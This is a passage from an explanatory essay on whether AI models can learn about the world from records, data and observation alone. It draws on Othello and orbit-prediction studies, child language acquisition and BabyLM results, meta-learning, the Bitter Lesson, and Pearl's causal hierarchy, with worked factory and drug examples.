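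The successful probes were fairly complex, and a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), notes that such a probe might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the model. Simple linear probes, which only take weighted sums and so can't compute much, had done badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed this doubt by showing that linear probes work well on the same model if they are trained to detect "mine" (the discs of the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent's) instead of black and white. This coding suits the model because the rules are the same for both players. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with what anyone could infer from the moves if discs never changed colour, and again found the strongest evidence for an internal board with the "mine" and "yours" coding.

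### Rules that work only on part of the board

The model works out the board less systematically than these results suggest. In 2024, researchers who traced some of its calculations found many small rules, each tied to one part of the board. When a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, for example, one rule makes the model more likely to treat B4, C4 and D4 as that player's discs. This is sometimes wrong, and later stages of the calculation have to correct it. The rule also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The researchers' best guess was that the model relies on many such rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a more general method. A person updates the board after each move, but the model may have been unable to do this because it has only eight layers of calculation for games of up to 60 moves.

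Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found that such models also lose information that doesn't affect the next move. They took models that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them a little further to fill in the whole board. The predicted boards often had discs of the wrong colour, yet these incorrect boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this to the training signal, which directly rewards whatever helps with the next token.

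Vafa and colleagues also assigned every board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained models on a few labelled games, and checked whether they gave the same label to different games that ended in the same board. A transformer, the standard design for language models, scored 0.703 out of 1 if it had already learned Othello and 0.708 if it hadn't. Othello training raised the scores of four other designs, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart. So the Othello model contains a representation of the board and uses it to choose moves, but a model of this kind may make little use of that representation when it learns a new task.

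The same could happen with a model trained on repair reports. It will pick up whatever affects the wording of the reports, and it may treat two different faults as one if mechanics describe them in the same words.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

The same paper includes the experiment with simulated solar systems that Mullainathan worked on, which produced several wrong laws of gravity. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million connections on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a series of positions at regular intervals. The model's predictions of planets' positions in systems that were not in its training data accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

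To test whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics, they trained it further on the true gravitational force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. In five samples of solar systems they found five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three didn't include distance. The same search found the right law every time when applied to a comparison program that was given the masses, positions and velocities.

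Part of this failure may come from the test. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier sun hardly does, so the model had little chance to learn the masses from positions alone. This doesn't explain why the model also failed to account for distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the model's design. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so it had to learn from the data that neighbouring bins are close together, and it never learned this well. Liu and colleagues used exact coordinates instead, with some random noise to make the model better at recovering from its own errors. They also varied how many past positions it could see. Over a short interval t, Newton's laws give

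next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × t²

so two positions are enough for a model that can work out the acceleration. When the model could see only two, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When it could see 100, the score for the force fell to about 0.9, but the probe recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit at 0.998. With a long record to look back on, the model had fitted ellipses, as Johannes Kepler did decades before Newton explained them.

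The ellipse-fitting model also made more accurate predictions, because its method is less sensitive to noise. This is a problem for the view that better prediction leads to deeper understanding, since the model with the shallower theory had the lower error. Liu and colleagues got the deeper theory by restricting the information available to the model, and they chose the restriction because they already knew the form of Newton's law. The restriction is fairly general, though, and builds in much less than a nativist would want.

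Neither study is much evidence about what a model can inherit from text. The orbit data contained only positions, whereas a physics textbook contains the law of gravity and worked examples. The sealed AI has both kinds of record. It can learn the laws of pharmacology from the writings of people who worked them out. But if it learns to predict the factory machine's sensor log, which nobody has interpreted, it may still be unable to identify what makes the machine stall.

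### Models as libraries

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors accept that language models inherit a great deal but deny that this makes them discoverers. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), they compare the models with writing, printing and libraries, which they call cultural technologies. A library gives people access to what others have discovered but makes no discoveries itself. Through perception and science, people test their beliefs against the world and revise them, while a model that learns to predict text passes on what people wrote, whether or not it was true. A culture needs both copying and discovery, because copying saves people from having to discover everything for themselves, but without discoveries there would be nothing worth copying. Farrell and colleagues add that such models should be most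 accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones, such as the new drug and new market that the sealed AI's operators are asking about.

Yiu and colleagues tested this by asking people and models to replace a missing tool. In one case, they had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. The teapot is the only sensible choice, although writers often mention rulers and compasses together. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, chose it 76% of the time, and one older model only 9%. When asked instead which object goes best with a compass, GPT-4 did almost as well as the adults.

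Newer models have closed this gap. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 new problems of the same kind, so that no model could have read the answers, and made them harder by adding a second tempting wrong option. In one, the best available tool for digging a hole is a table-tennis racket. GPT-4o scored 85%, level with 100 British adults, when told to assess each object before choosing. Without that instruction, it scored 12 to 14 percentage points below the adults. Gjerde and colleagues also point out that nobody took the original study to show that children can't innovate, even though the children in it trailed the adults by more than GPT-4 trailed the children.

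Gopnik's group also used a machine that lights up when the right blocks are on it. In some versions any one of the special blocks is enough, and in others it takes a combination. Four-year-olds worked out the machine by playing with it. Language models that read descriptions of the children's tests did not. (Some models cited the group's own earlier papers in their answers, which shows how hard it is to keep a test new.)

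Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave a similar task to six later models and let them choose which objects to test. Two of four objects worked the machine, either each on its own or only together. When the machine needed both, OpenAI's GPT-5 identified the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, as did 34 of 51 adults. GPT-5's successful trials took about ten tests on average, compared with eleven for successful adults and between eight and nine for the best adults. The weakest of the six models succeeded in one of 24 trials.

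No children took part, and adults are unusually bad at this problem because they tend to assume that one object is enough, which young children don't. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that earlier language-model agents shared the adults' bias. It isn't yet known whether models match children here, but the blanket claim that they fail at such tasks is out of date. The newer results don't prove that records are enough. OpenAI trained GPT-5 by reinforcement learning as well as on text, and these experiments can't separate what it inherited from what it learned by trial and error.

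### Skills that people don't write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but can't put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Cyclists keep their balance by steering in the direction they are falling, and Polanyi worked out that, for a given lean, a rider going half as fast must turn four times as tightly. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't help anyone to ride.

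Scientists depend on tacit knowledge too. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. No laboratory got one to work from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, gives a reason to expect large gaps of this kind. Mice can move about and handle objects without language or much data, so he infers that brains, including ours, have an innate ability to model the physical world. If he is right, people are born with some of the most basic physical knowledge and have had little reason to explain it to one another in writing.

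People who expect records to be enough reply that text is only one kind of record. Video shows how a mechanic holds a spanner, even if the mechanic couldn't describe it. But video usually leaves out the actions, such as how hard the mechanic pushed. In 2022 OpenAI got round this in the computer game Minecraft. It paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while it recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements, and trained a network to work out these actions from the video. That network labelled 70,000 hours of video from the web, and a second network learned from the labelled video to chop down trees and build simple tools. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 later learned to mine diamonds in the same game from recordings alone.

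Recording actions is harder outside a computer. In 2023, robotics laboratories pooled more than a million recordings of robots at work, from 22 types of robot. This partly answers Javed's point that one body can't simply copy another's movements, because a network that learns from many bodies gets some evidence of how the right movement depends on the body. But people have to steer robots or fit them with sensors to make these recordings, whereas the web was created for purposes other than training AI. Even then, the recordings may leave out information such as how a loose bolt feels to turn.

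### A child's words and a model's tokens

The leading American AI companies don't publish how much text they used to train their 2026 models. Alibaba says it trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, and the newest models have probably used at least as many. At King's estimate of 10 million tokens a year, a ten-year-old has heard about 100 million. Qwen3's training data is 360,000 times larger, and a child would need about 3.6 million years to hear that much. Tenenbaum notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was trained on more than a human lifetime's worth of data.

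The comparison is less lopsided if it includes what children see. Yann LeCun has estimated that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, and a child is awake for some 16,000 hours in the first four years. If a token takes up about four bytes,

child's eyes: 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

model's text: 36 trillion × 4 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The totals are about the same, but the bytes aren't equally informative, so the totals don't show that a child and a model have had the same amount of experience. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes and learns almost nothing from most of them, while people wrote the text to tell each other things. The figures do show that a child learns language from far fewer words than a model does, and networks trained on a child's share of text can learn much of grammar too. But general skill at language can't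 supply facts that the text never mentions, such as the melting point of a particular metal.

For any particular question, the total amount recorded matters less than whether someone recorded the right thing. Programming is very well recorded because its product is text, and programmers publish their code along with its history of changes, error messages and test results. A mathematical proof contains nearly everything a reader needs to check it. A plumber's work usually leaves no record except an invoice. Manufacturers keep the details of their processes secret. Failed experiments often go unreported, so even a model trained on everything in print gets too favorable a picture of what works. AI companies can pay people to fill some of these gaps. Farrell and colleagues note that these companies already employ tens of thousands of people to rate models' answers, but a rating records what a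 person thinks of an answer, which may differ from how well the answer would work in practice.

The sealed AI's three questions differ in the same way. The AI can inherit a good first guess about the untested drug from the large literature on the liver and on similar drugs. The unfamiliar machine probably has a manual, but the technician who can tell from its sound that it is about to stall may never have written that down. For the new market, the AI has about a month of prices and whatever it can infer from price rises in older markets.

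## Can the built-in part itself be learned?

Nativists think children can learn to talk after hearing so few words because of what they are born with. Empiricists reply that a general learner can pick up whatever helps it learn quickly by practising on other tasks first. If the empiricists are right, engineers needn't work out which structure to build into an AI, because the AI can acquire its own. The two sides have argued most about grammar.

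### Two claims about grammar

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) distinguish two claims that people often conflate. The strong claim is that no amount of language could teach a learner grammar unless some grammar was innate. The weak claim is that the language children actually hear isn't enough to teach them grammar without innate help. Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument supports the weak claim. The strong claim has become less popular among linguists, though it still appears in a widely used textbook.

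Large language models are good evidence against the strong claim. Their designers built in no nouns, verbs or phrases, yet the models rarely write an ungrammatical sentence. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) generated 4,500 pairs of sentences from templates. In each pair, only one sentence breaks a rule that nativists think children could not learn from what they hear. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 preferred the grammatical sentence more than 90% of the time in all nine categories. Its training data probably includes linguists' discussions of these rules, but is unlikely to include many of the pairs.

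GPT-5.4's success doesn't directly test the weak claim, because current models train on trillions of words, while estimates of what a child hears by age five range from 6 to 60 million. To test the claim directly, someone has to train a model on about as many words as a child hears.

### Ten million words, or a hundred million

Since 2023, researchers in a yearly competition called the BabyLM challenge have trained language models from scratch on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score close to 90%, and a group's pooled judgements score 96%.

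In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) found that the best results were 81% from 10 million words and 86% from 100 million. Both came from GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which learns by filling gaps in sentences as well as by predicting the next word. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to the equivalent of ten passes through the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no competitor in the 100-million-word track beat a GPT-BERT model retrained under this limit. Models also remained below human level on GLUE, a set of tests that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another.

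Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a fourth round of BabyLM with a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that on 6 May 2026, before the final results, the leading score on the English test was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words.

The models score within a few points of humans on BLiMP, but most of BLiMP covers constructions that children hear often. Nativists rest their case on rare ones, so Yang and colleagues built a separate test covering four topics. One is Chomsky's questions, in which a child has to move the "is" of the main clause. Two others are what words like "himself" can refer to (nobody says "The uncle said the queen admires himself") and when "want to" can shrink to "wanna". The fourth is the limits on forming questions, which rule out "Who did he leave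 after meeting?" as a way to ask whom he met before leaving.

They trained models on text meant to resemble what children hear, after deleting every sentence they counted as direct evidence for the right rule. A transformer trained on 10 million words still did better than chance on all four topics, though only slightly on Chomsky's questions (56%) and on "himself" (53%). Putting the deleted sentences back made no consistent difference. Pullum, Scholz and their critics were arguing about how often parents say such sentences, but that hardly matters for these models.

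After training on 100 million words, the models' accuracy on "himself" rose to 73%, but on Chomsky's questions it was 52%, no better than guessing. Children improve much faster. In Crain and Nakayama's experiment, children under about four and a half got 38% of the questions right, and older ones got 80%. In another study, children's accuracy on "himself" rose from 58% at four to 89% at six. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the children had to produce or interpret sentences, while the models only had to choose between two. If anything, 38% is too low a measure of what the younger children knew, since none of them made the mistake that Chomsky's argument is about.

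Yang and colleagues then tried building in some grammar, including with a design that steers a model's attention towards words that are close together in the sentence's grammatical structure. This design improved general grammar scores more than anything else they tried. It also helped with Chomsky's questions and "himself", but not with the limits on forming questions. So even a learner with one plausible piece of innate grammar falls short of children, as the general learners do. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute nor prove the weak claim, which seems right.

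### Sixty-one hours from a child's head camera

A model that learns only from text never sees what people are talking about. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking hours and supplied some 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

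One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less alike if they didn't. Parents say "ball" more often when a ball is in view, so the list for "ball" came to resemble the lists for pictures of balls. Given a word and four frames from the recordings, the model picked the right frame 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It scored 35% on photographs of objects it hadn't seen before. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, the model did little better than chance.

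Some psychologists had argued that children need special assumptions to learn words, for example that each object has only one name. The model learned words without them. But it had help that no baby gets, because transcripts divide speech into words. The child also pointed the camera by turning towards whatever was interesting. The test mostly used names of things a camera can see, and a result about nouns doesn't tell us much about Chomsky's questions.

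### What a machine can show about children

A machine that learns differently from a child can refute some claims about children but not others. The weak nativist claim is that no learner without innate grammar could acquire a child's grammar from a child's data. A single machine that did so without innate grammar would be a counterexample, however little it resembled a child. Children might still have innate grammar and use it, but nativists could no longer argue that they must. A machine's failure would be much weaker evidence for the claim, because a better general learner might still succeed.

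A counterexample would have to work from the kind of data a child gets, and researchers disagree about what counts as such data. Bazin and colleagues point out that only about 19% of the training text for GPT-BERT's winning 2024 entry was transcribed speech, and about 10% was speech to children. Models are also trained on the same text several times, while a child hears each sentence once. On the other hand, a child sees gestures and faces and gets answers to questions, which the models do not.

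A model needs to provide much more than a counterexample to show how children learn. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 small models and compared them with 54 Hebrew-speaking children. In 46 of the models, as in the children, skill with simple sentences came first, then questions, then relative clauses. But the models' apparent success with relative clauses came from making the verb agree with the nearest noun. On sentences like "The dog that the boys chase barks", where this shortcut gives the wrong verb, they did no better than chance. The resemblance to children was therefore partly superficial, and the models might have learned the three skills in that order only because simple sentences are more common.

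### How a learner can acquire a prior

If a learner has many related tasks, it can find out what they have in common and use this as its prior for the next one. Suppose an AI has recorded 20 stalls from each of 100 factory machines. Every stall came from either a valve or a pump. In half of the machines the valve caused about 95% of the stalls, and in the other half it caused about 5%. Now a new machine stalls for the first time, and the cause is the valve. By Bayes' rule, there is a 95% chance that this is a machine with a bad valve, so the probability that the valve will also cause the next stall is

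0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

An AI that lacked the records and considered every possible share of valve stalls equally likely would put the probability at only 2/3. After n valve stalls in a row, its estimate would be (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so it would need nine to be as confident as the first AI was after one. The first AI inferred from the records that machines come in two kinds. But if the new machine is of a third kind, in which both parts are equally unreliable, this AI's prior will make it overconfident.

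The built-in part of a neural network can be learned through meta-learning, which trains the network on many tasks so that it needs few examples of a new one. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, using artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a rule, such as one or more copies of AB. A program generated the languages, favouring those with short rules. In each round, the researchers copied the network, trained the copy on some strings from one language and tested it on other strings from the same language. They then adjusted the original network's starting connections so that a fresh copy would learn that language better.

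After 25,000 rounds, McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 languages it hadn't practised on. It learned them from almost as few examples as a Bayesian program designed for the purpose, while an untrained network of the same design needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian program. The Bayesian program took up to seven days to learn a language, and the network never took more than two and a half minutes. This speed let them train the network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, and it learned some features of English better than a standard network did.

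In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that the network has no Bayesian prior, only a good starting point that it abandons if training on a new language goes on too long. They tested it on the rule that a string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 As, the network got the 25 most common strings right. But it correctly predicted where a string should end only up to 38 As, and beyond that it predicted the end too soon. A hundred times more examples raised the limit only to 45. The Bayesian program had learned the rule itself, which works for any number of As.

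A good starting point is still an inductive bias, so McCoy and Griffiths did show that a network can acquire one from practice. Well and colleagues showed that this bias is narrower than the one McCoy and Griffiths meant to pass on. A nativist could also reply that people chose the practice languages and the preference for short rules.

Language models develop a similar ability, called in-context learning, without anyone setting up separate practice tasks. The model picks up a task from examples in its input while its connections stay fixed. For example, someone might give it three invented words with their meanings and ask it to use them in a sentence. Ordinary text contains many small tasks of this kind, such as continuing a list, table or glossary, and a model that works out the pattern early predicts the rest better. Part of the mechanism seems to be "induction heads", components that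 find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

Models need a lot of text to learn to do this. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing the BabyLM models by prompting alone, without training them further on each task, but concluded that the models had been trained on too little text for in-context learning to work reliably. They cite earlier work in which induction heads appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At King's rate of 10 million tokens a year, a child would take 250 to 500 years to encounter that many.

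### A video game without familiar objects

People, too, learn quickly partly because of what they already know. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues at Berkeley built a simple video game in which players climb ladders, avoid monsters and spikes, and carry a key to a door. Players usually finished it in about two minutes, without instructions. The researchers then made versions with the same layout but fewer familiar cues. In some, plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures, so nothing looked like a key or a monster. In others, players couldn't tell objects from the background, or things that looked alike no longer behaved alike. When nearly all these cues were removed, players took more than 20 minutes and died far more often.

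A reinforcement learning program that played a similar game took about as long whether or not the pictures made sense, because it had no prior expectations about ladders. So at least part of people's advantage over such programs comes from earlier knowledge rather than a better way of learning. General expectations, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating, helped the players more than knowing what a key is for. Spelke would count some of these expectations as core knowledge. But the players were adults with years of experience with objects, and often with games, so the study can't show which expectations were innate.

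### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

Engineers have to decide whether to supply such expectations by hand. Sutton argued against it in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He found that in seventy years of AI work, researchers had repeatedly built in what they knew about a problem, which helped for a while, until a general method with far more computing power overtook them. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that people should build in only general methods, mainly search and learning, and use these to discover the rest.

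The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week that people still supply a good deal of structure. Sutton had cited modern image recognition as an example of his lesson, but it relied on convolution, which people designed using what they knew about images. Marcus makes the same point about the tree search in AlphaZero. Brooks also objected to the huge amounts of data and computing these systems need, when a child can learn from very little.

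Sutton's history is a good guide to fields where data and computing keep getting cheaper, and the later decline of convolution fits it. It is a weaker guide where each new observation stays expensive, since more computing doesn't make liver cells grow faster, for example. Sutton told Patel he wasn't sure language models were an example of the lesson. They use enormous amounts of computing, but they also learn from a vast body of human knowledge.

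Nativists about animals can also accept the lesson, because evolution is a general search method that produced innate structure by running for a very long time.

### Who pays for the earlier learning

If evolution or pre-training supplied the prior, the trial and error happened earlier. Campbell would say this is true of all knowledge. But the resources required can depend greatly on when the trial and error happened and who or what went through it.

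In the factory example, the AI needed 2,000 earlier stalls to learn a prior that prevents eight stalls on each new machine. If those earlier stalls had happened only for the AI's benefit, the prior would have to be used on 250 machines to prevent as many stalls as it took to learn. A factory with one new machine would do better without it. A manufacturer with 10,000 machines would save 78,000 stalls overall, because it can copy the prior to all of them for almost nothing. Evolution works similarly, since every newborn colt benefits from the deaths of earlier animals that couldn't walk. However, a colt can inherit only what its genome can hold, whereas an engineer can copy every connection in a trained network.

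Earlier practice can also take far fewer resources than the practice it replaces. McCoy and Griffiths' network practised on languages that a program made up, which took only computing time, and then learned some English from fewer examples. It avoided some of the experience it would otherwise have needed, rather than just having it sooner. With pre-training on text, other people have already run the trials, so the sealed AI's operators don't have to repeat them. But if the new drug harms the liver in a way that no earlier drug did, the AI's prior may point to the wrong tests, and the operators will have to run those as well as the right ones.

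## Can watching replace acting?

Letting the AI watch for longer may not save the operators from paying for tests, because watching can leave a learner unable to tell a cause from an effect, however much it records.

### The belt and the vibration

Suppose the factory machine's log records at random moments whether the drive belt is loose (X) and whether the machine is vibrating (Y). Each is true half the time, and the two agree 80% of the time. A loose belt could be making the machine vibrate, or vibration could be loosening the belt.

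If X causes Y, the belt is loose in half of the entries, and the vibration matches the state of the belt with a probability of 0.8. Both occur in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of entries, neither occurs in another 40%, and each occurs alone in 10%. If Y causes X, the same calculation with the names swapped gives the same four percentages. The likelihood ratio is 1 for every entry, so a million more entries would not change the odds. A preference for short programs doesn't help decide between the two explanations either, because they are equally long.

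A technician can settle the matter by loosening the belt by hand. If loose belts cause vibration, the machine will then vibrate in 80% of trials. If vibration loosens belts, her action won't affect the vibration, and the machine will vibrate in the usual 50%. Each trial with vibration multiplies the odds that X causes Y by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and each trial without it multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. If the machine vibrates in 16 of 20 trials, the odds change by a factor of

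1.6^16 × 0.4^4 ≈ 47

With 20 trials, the technician can conclude that X causes Y if the machine vibrates at least 14 times, and that Y causes X otherwise. She will be right more than 90% of the time, whichever is true.

This assumes that one of the two causes the other. A worn mounting could instead be both loosening the belt and shaking the machine, and it could produce the same log. The machine would then again vibrate in half of the trials in which the technician loosened the belt by hand. To distinguish this from vibration loosening the belt, the technician would also have to shake the machine and see whether the belt loosens.

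### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. The first is association, or what we can infer about one thing from seeing another, such as how often machines with loose belts vibrate. The second is intervention, or what would happen if someone set a variable. Pearl writes the probability of Y after someone sets X as P(Y | do(X)), to distinguish it from P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases where X happened on its own. The third is counterfactuals, or how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different.

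*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented drug to show how the levels can lead to opposite conclusions. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug saves all of them but kills everyone else. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, which nobody else has, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, so most of the people who take it are ones it helps.

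A counterfactual question about the same drug is what percentage of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken it. The answer is about 2%, but no experiment could measure this directly, because nobody can go back and treat the patients who died. Even a perfect trial can fail to answer such questions. If half of patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it, the treatment may do nothing, or it may save some patients and kill an equal number of others.

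Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that, for almost all causal models, complete data from one level are not enough to answer every question at the levels above. A causal model here is a set of rules for how each variable gets its value from other variables and from chance. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero probability of being an exception. One exception is a model in which Y always copies X, where experiments are enough to answer the counterfactual questions too. But there are no exceptions between the lowest two levels, because for every model, another one fits all the same observations and gives different results under intervention. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a related theorem without assigning probabilities to models.

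The theorem is a serious problem for the view that a strong enough reasoner needs little data, because it holds no matter how many observations or how much computing power the learner has. However, it applies only to a learner that has nothing but the data. Bareinboim and colleagues say they haven't shown that causal inference from observations is impossible, since a learner can often do it with a few assumptions about how the data arose.

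### When observations are enough

The invented drug shows how much such an assumption can do. Suppose the AI knows that doctors went by blood pressure and by nothing else that affects survival. It can then compare patients who have the same blood pressure. Among those who took the drug, everyone with high blood pressure survived, but only 1.64% of the others did. Since 23.75% of all patients have high blood pressure, the survival rate if everyone took the drug would be

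0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.40. Without giving the drug to anyone, the AI has found that it does more harm than good. But if the AI wrongly believed that the drug caused high blood pressure, it would have no reason to separate the patients in this way, and would conclude from the same records that the drug saves lives.

Sometimes events that no researcher arranged can serve as an experiment. In the 1850s, two companies supplied water to houses on the same London streets, and only one had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. The physician John Snow found 37 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among that company's customers and 315 among the other's. Because the customers were neighbours and otherwise much alike, the water was the likely cause. The sealed AI could look for a similar event in the new market, such as a strike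 at one supplier that raised only one seller's price. Such events don't always occur when a learner needs them, which is why Cavendish had to build his own apparatus.

Time order helps too, because effects don't come before their causes. If the log had recorded exactly when each belt came loose, and vibration always started afterwards, the AI could rule out vibration as the cause. But one event can come before another without causing it, as a falling barometer comes before a storm. The worn mounting might loosen the belt first and shake the machine later, and the AI couldn't rule that out.

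With three or more variables, correlations alone can reveal the direction of some causal links. Suppose power cuts and jammed gears are unrelated, and each can stop a machine. Among stopped machines, the two are related, because if the power was on, a jam is more likely. When two variables are unrelated overall but related among cases with a particular result, they are usually causes of that result. This test assumes that no hidden variable produces the pattern and that no two influences cancel exactly.

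Random noise can also help show which of two variables causes the other. Suppose X is the roll of a die, and Y is X plus 1 if a coin lands heads and X otherwise. Whatever X is, Y is equally likely to be X or X + 1. But the uncertainty about X depends on Y. If Y is 4, X could be 3 or 4, but if Y is 7, X must be 6. An AI that assumes an effect is its cause plus unrelated noise can infer that X is the cause. In 2006 Shohei Shimizu and colleagues developed a method of this kind for straight-line relationships. It doesn't work if the cause and the noise both follow bell curves, because the relationship then looks the same in both directions. It can't help with the belt either.

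### How many experiments it takes

When observation doesn't settle the direction of some causal links, someone has to experiment. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to identify all the causal links among N variables. They assume that no hidden variable influences two of the measured ones, that the sample is unbiased, that there are no feedback loops, and that each experiment has enough trials to show exactly which variables are independent.

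If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables, where N is at least three, and in the worst case every strategy needs that many. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, independently of each other, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough. For 1,024 variables, that means 11 experiments instead of 1,023.

The smaller number is possible because one experiment can test many pairs of variables at once. A researcher can find out how two variables are linked by randomising one and leaving the other alone, and also observing both without touching either. Suppose there are eight variables, numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third experiments do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every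 pair, at least one of these experiments randomises exactly one of the two. In a fourth experiment, the researcher observes all eight variables without setting any.

Biologists can sometimes suppress several genes at once, but few laboratories could control 512 variables in one experiment. With a limit of 16 controlled variables at a time, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives 191 experiments for 1,024 variables. Each experiment may also need many trials, as the belt did. A human liver has plenty of feedback loops and hidden causes, so the sealed AI's operators can't use the formula to work out how many tests their drug needs.

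A learner also has to use its experiments well. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested language models on 48 puzzles with four to seven variables each, and let them set one variable at a time. The score combined the share of a model's proposed links that were right, including their direction, with the share of true links it found. A standard statistical algorithm scored 14% from observations alone and 43% when it could also intervene, using a simple rule to choose its interventions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36% without interventions and 32% with them. GPT-5.4 scored 23% either way, about the same as random guessing. Stronger models have come out since, but the result shows that being able to intervene helps little if a learner chooses its interventions badly or misreads the results. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Shen, 2026) attributes 94% of the classified errors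 in puzzles with linear relationships to how AI agents designed their experiments, and the rest to how they interpreted the results.

### Choosing what to ask

A learner can also save effort by choosing which facts to find out, even if it changes nothing in the world. Computer scientists call this active learning. Suppose the factory machine stalls above some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and an AI wants to predict correctly for all but a fraction e of that range. If it gets results for random temperatures, it needs about 1/e of them, or 100 for an error of 1%. If it can choose, it asks about 50 degrees first. If the machine stalls there, it asks about 25, and otherwise about 75. Each answer halves the range that could contain the threshold, so it needs only about

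log₂(1/e) = log₂(100) ≈ 7

questions. For an error of 0.1%, it needs about 10 questions instead of 1,000.

Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* shows that this advantage can disappear after a small change to the problem. Suppose the machine stalls only within one of 100 possible bands, each one degree wide. If the AI asks about one temperature and the machine runs normally there, 99 bands remain, so the AI may as well choose temperatures at random. If the band is 20 degrees wide, however, about five random questions will usually find it, and the AI can then locate each edge by repeated halving. How much choosing helps therefore depends on the answer, which the AI doesn't know in advance.

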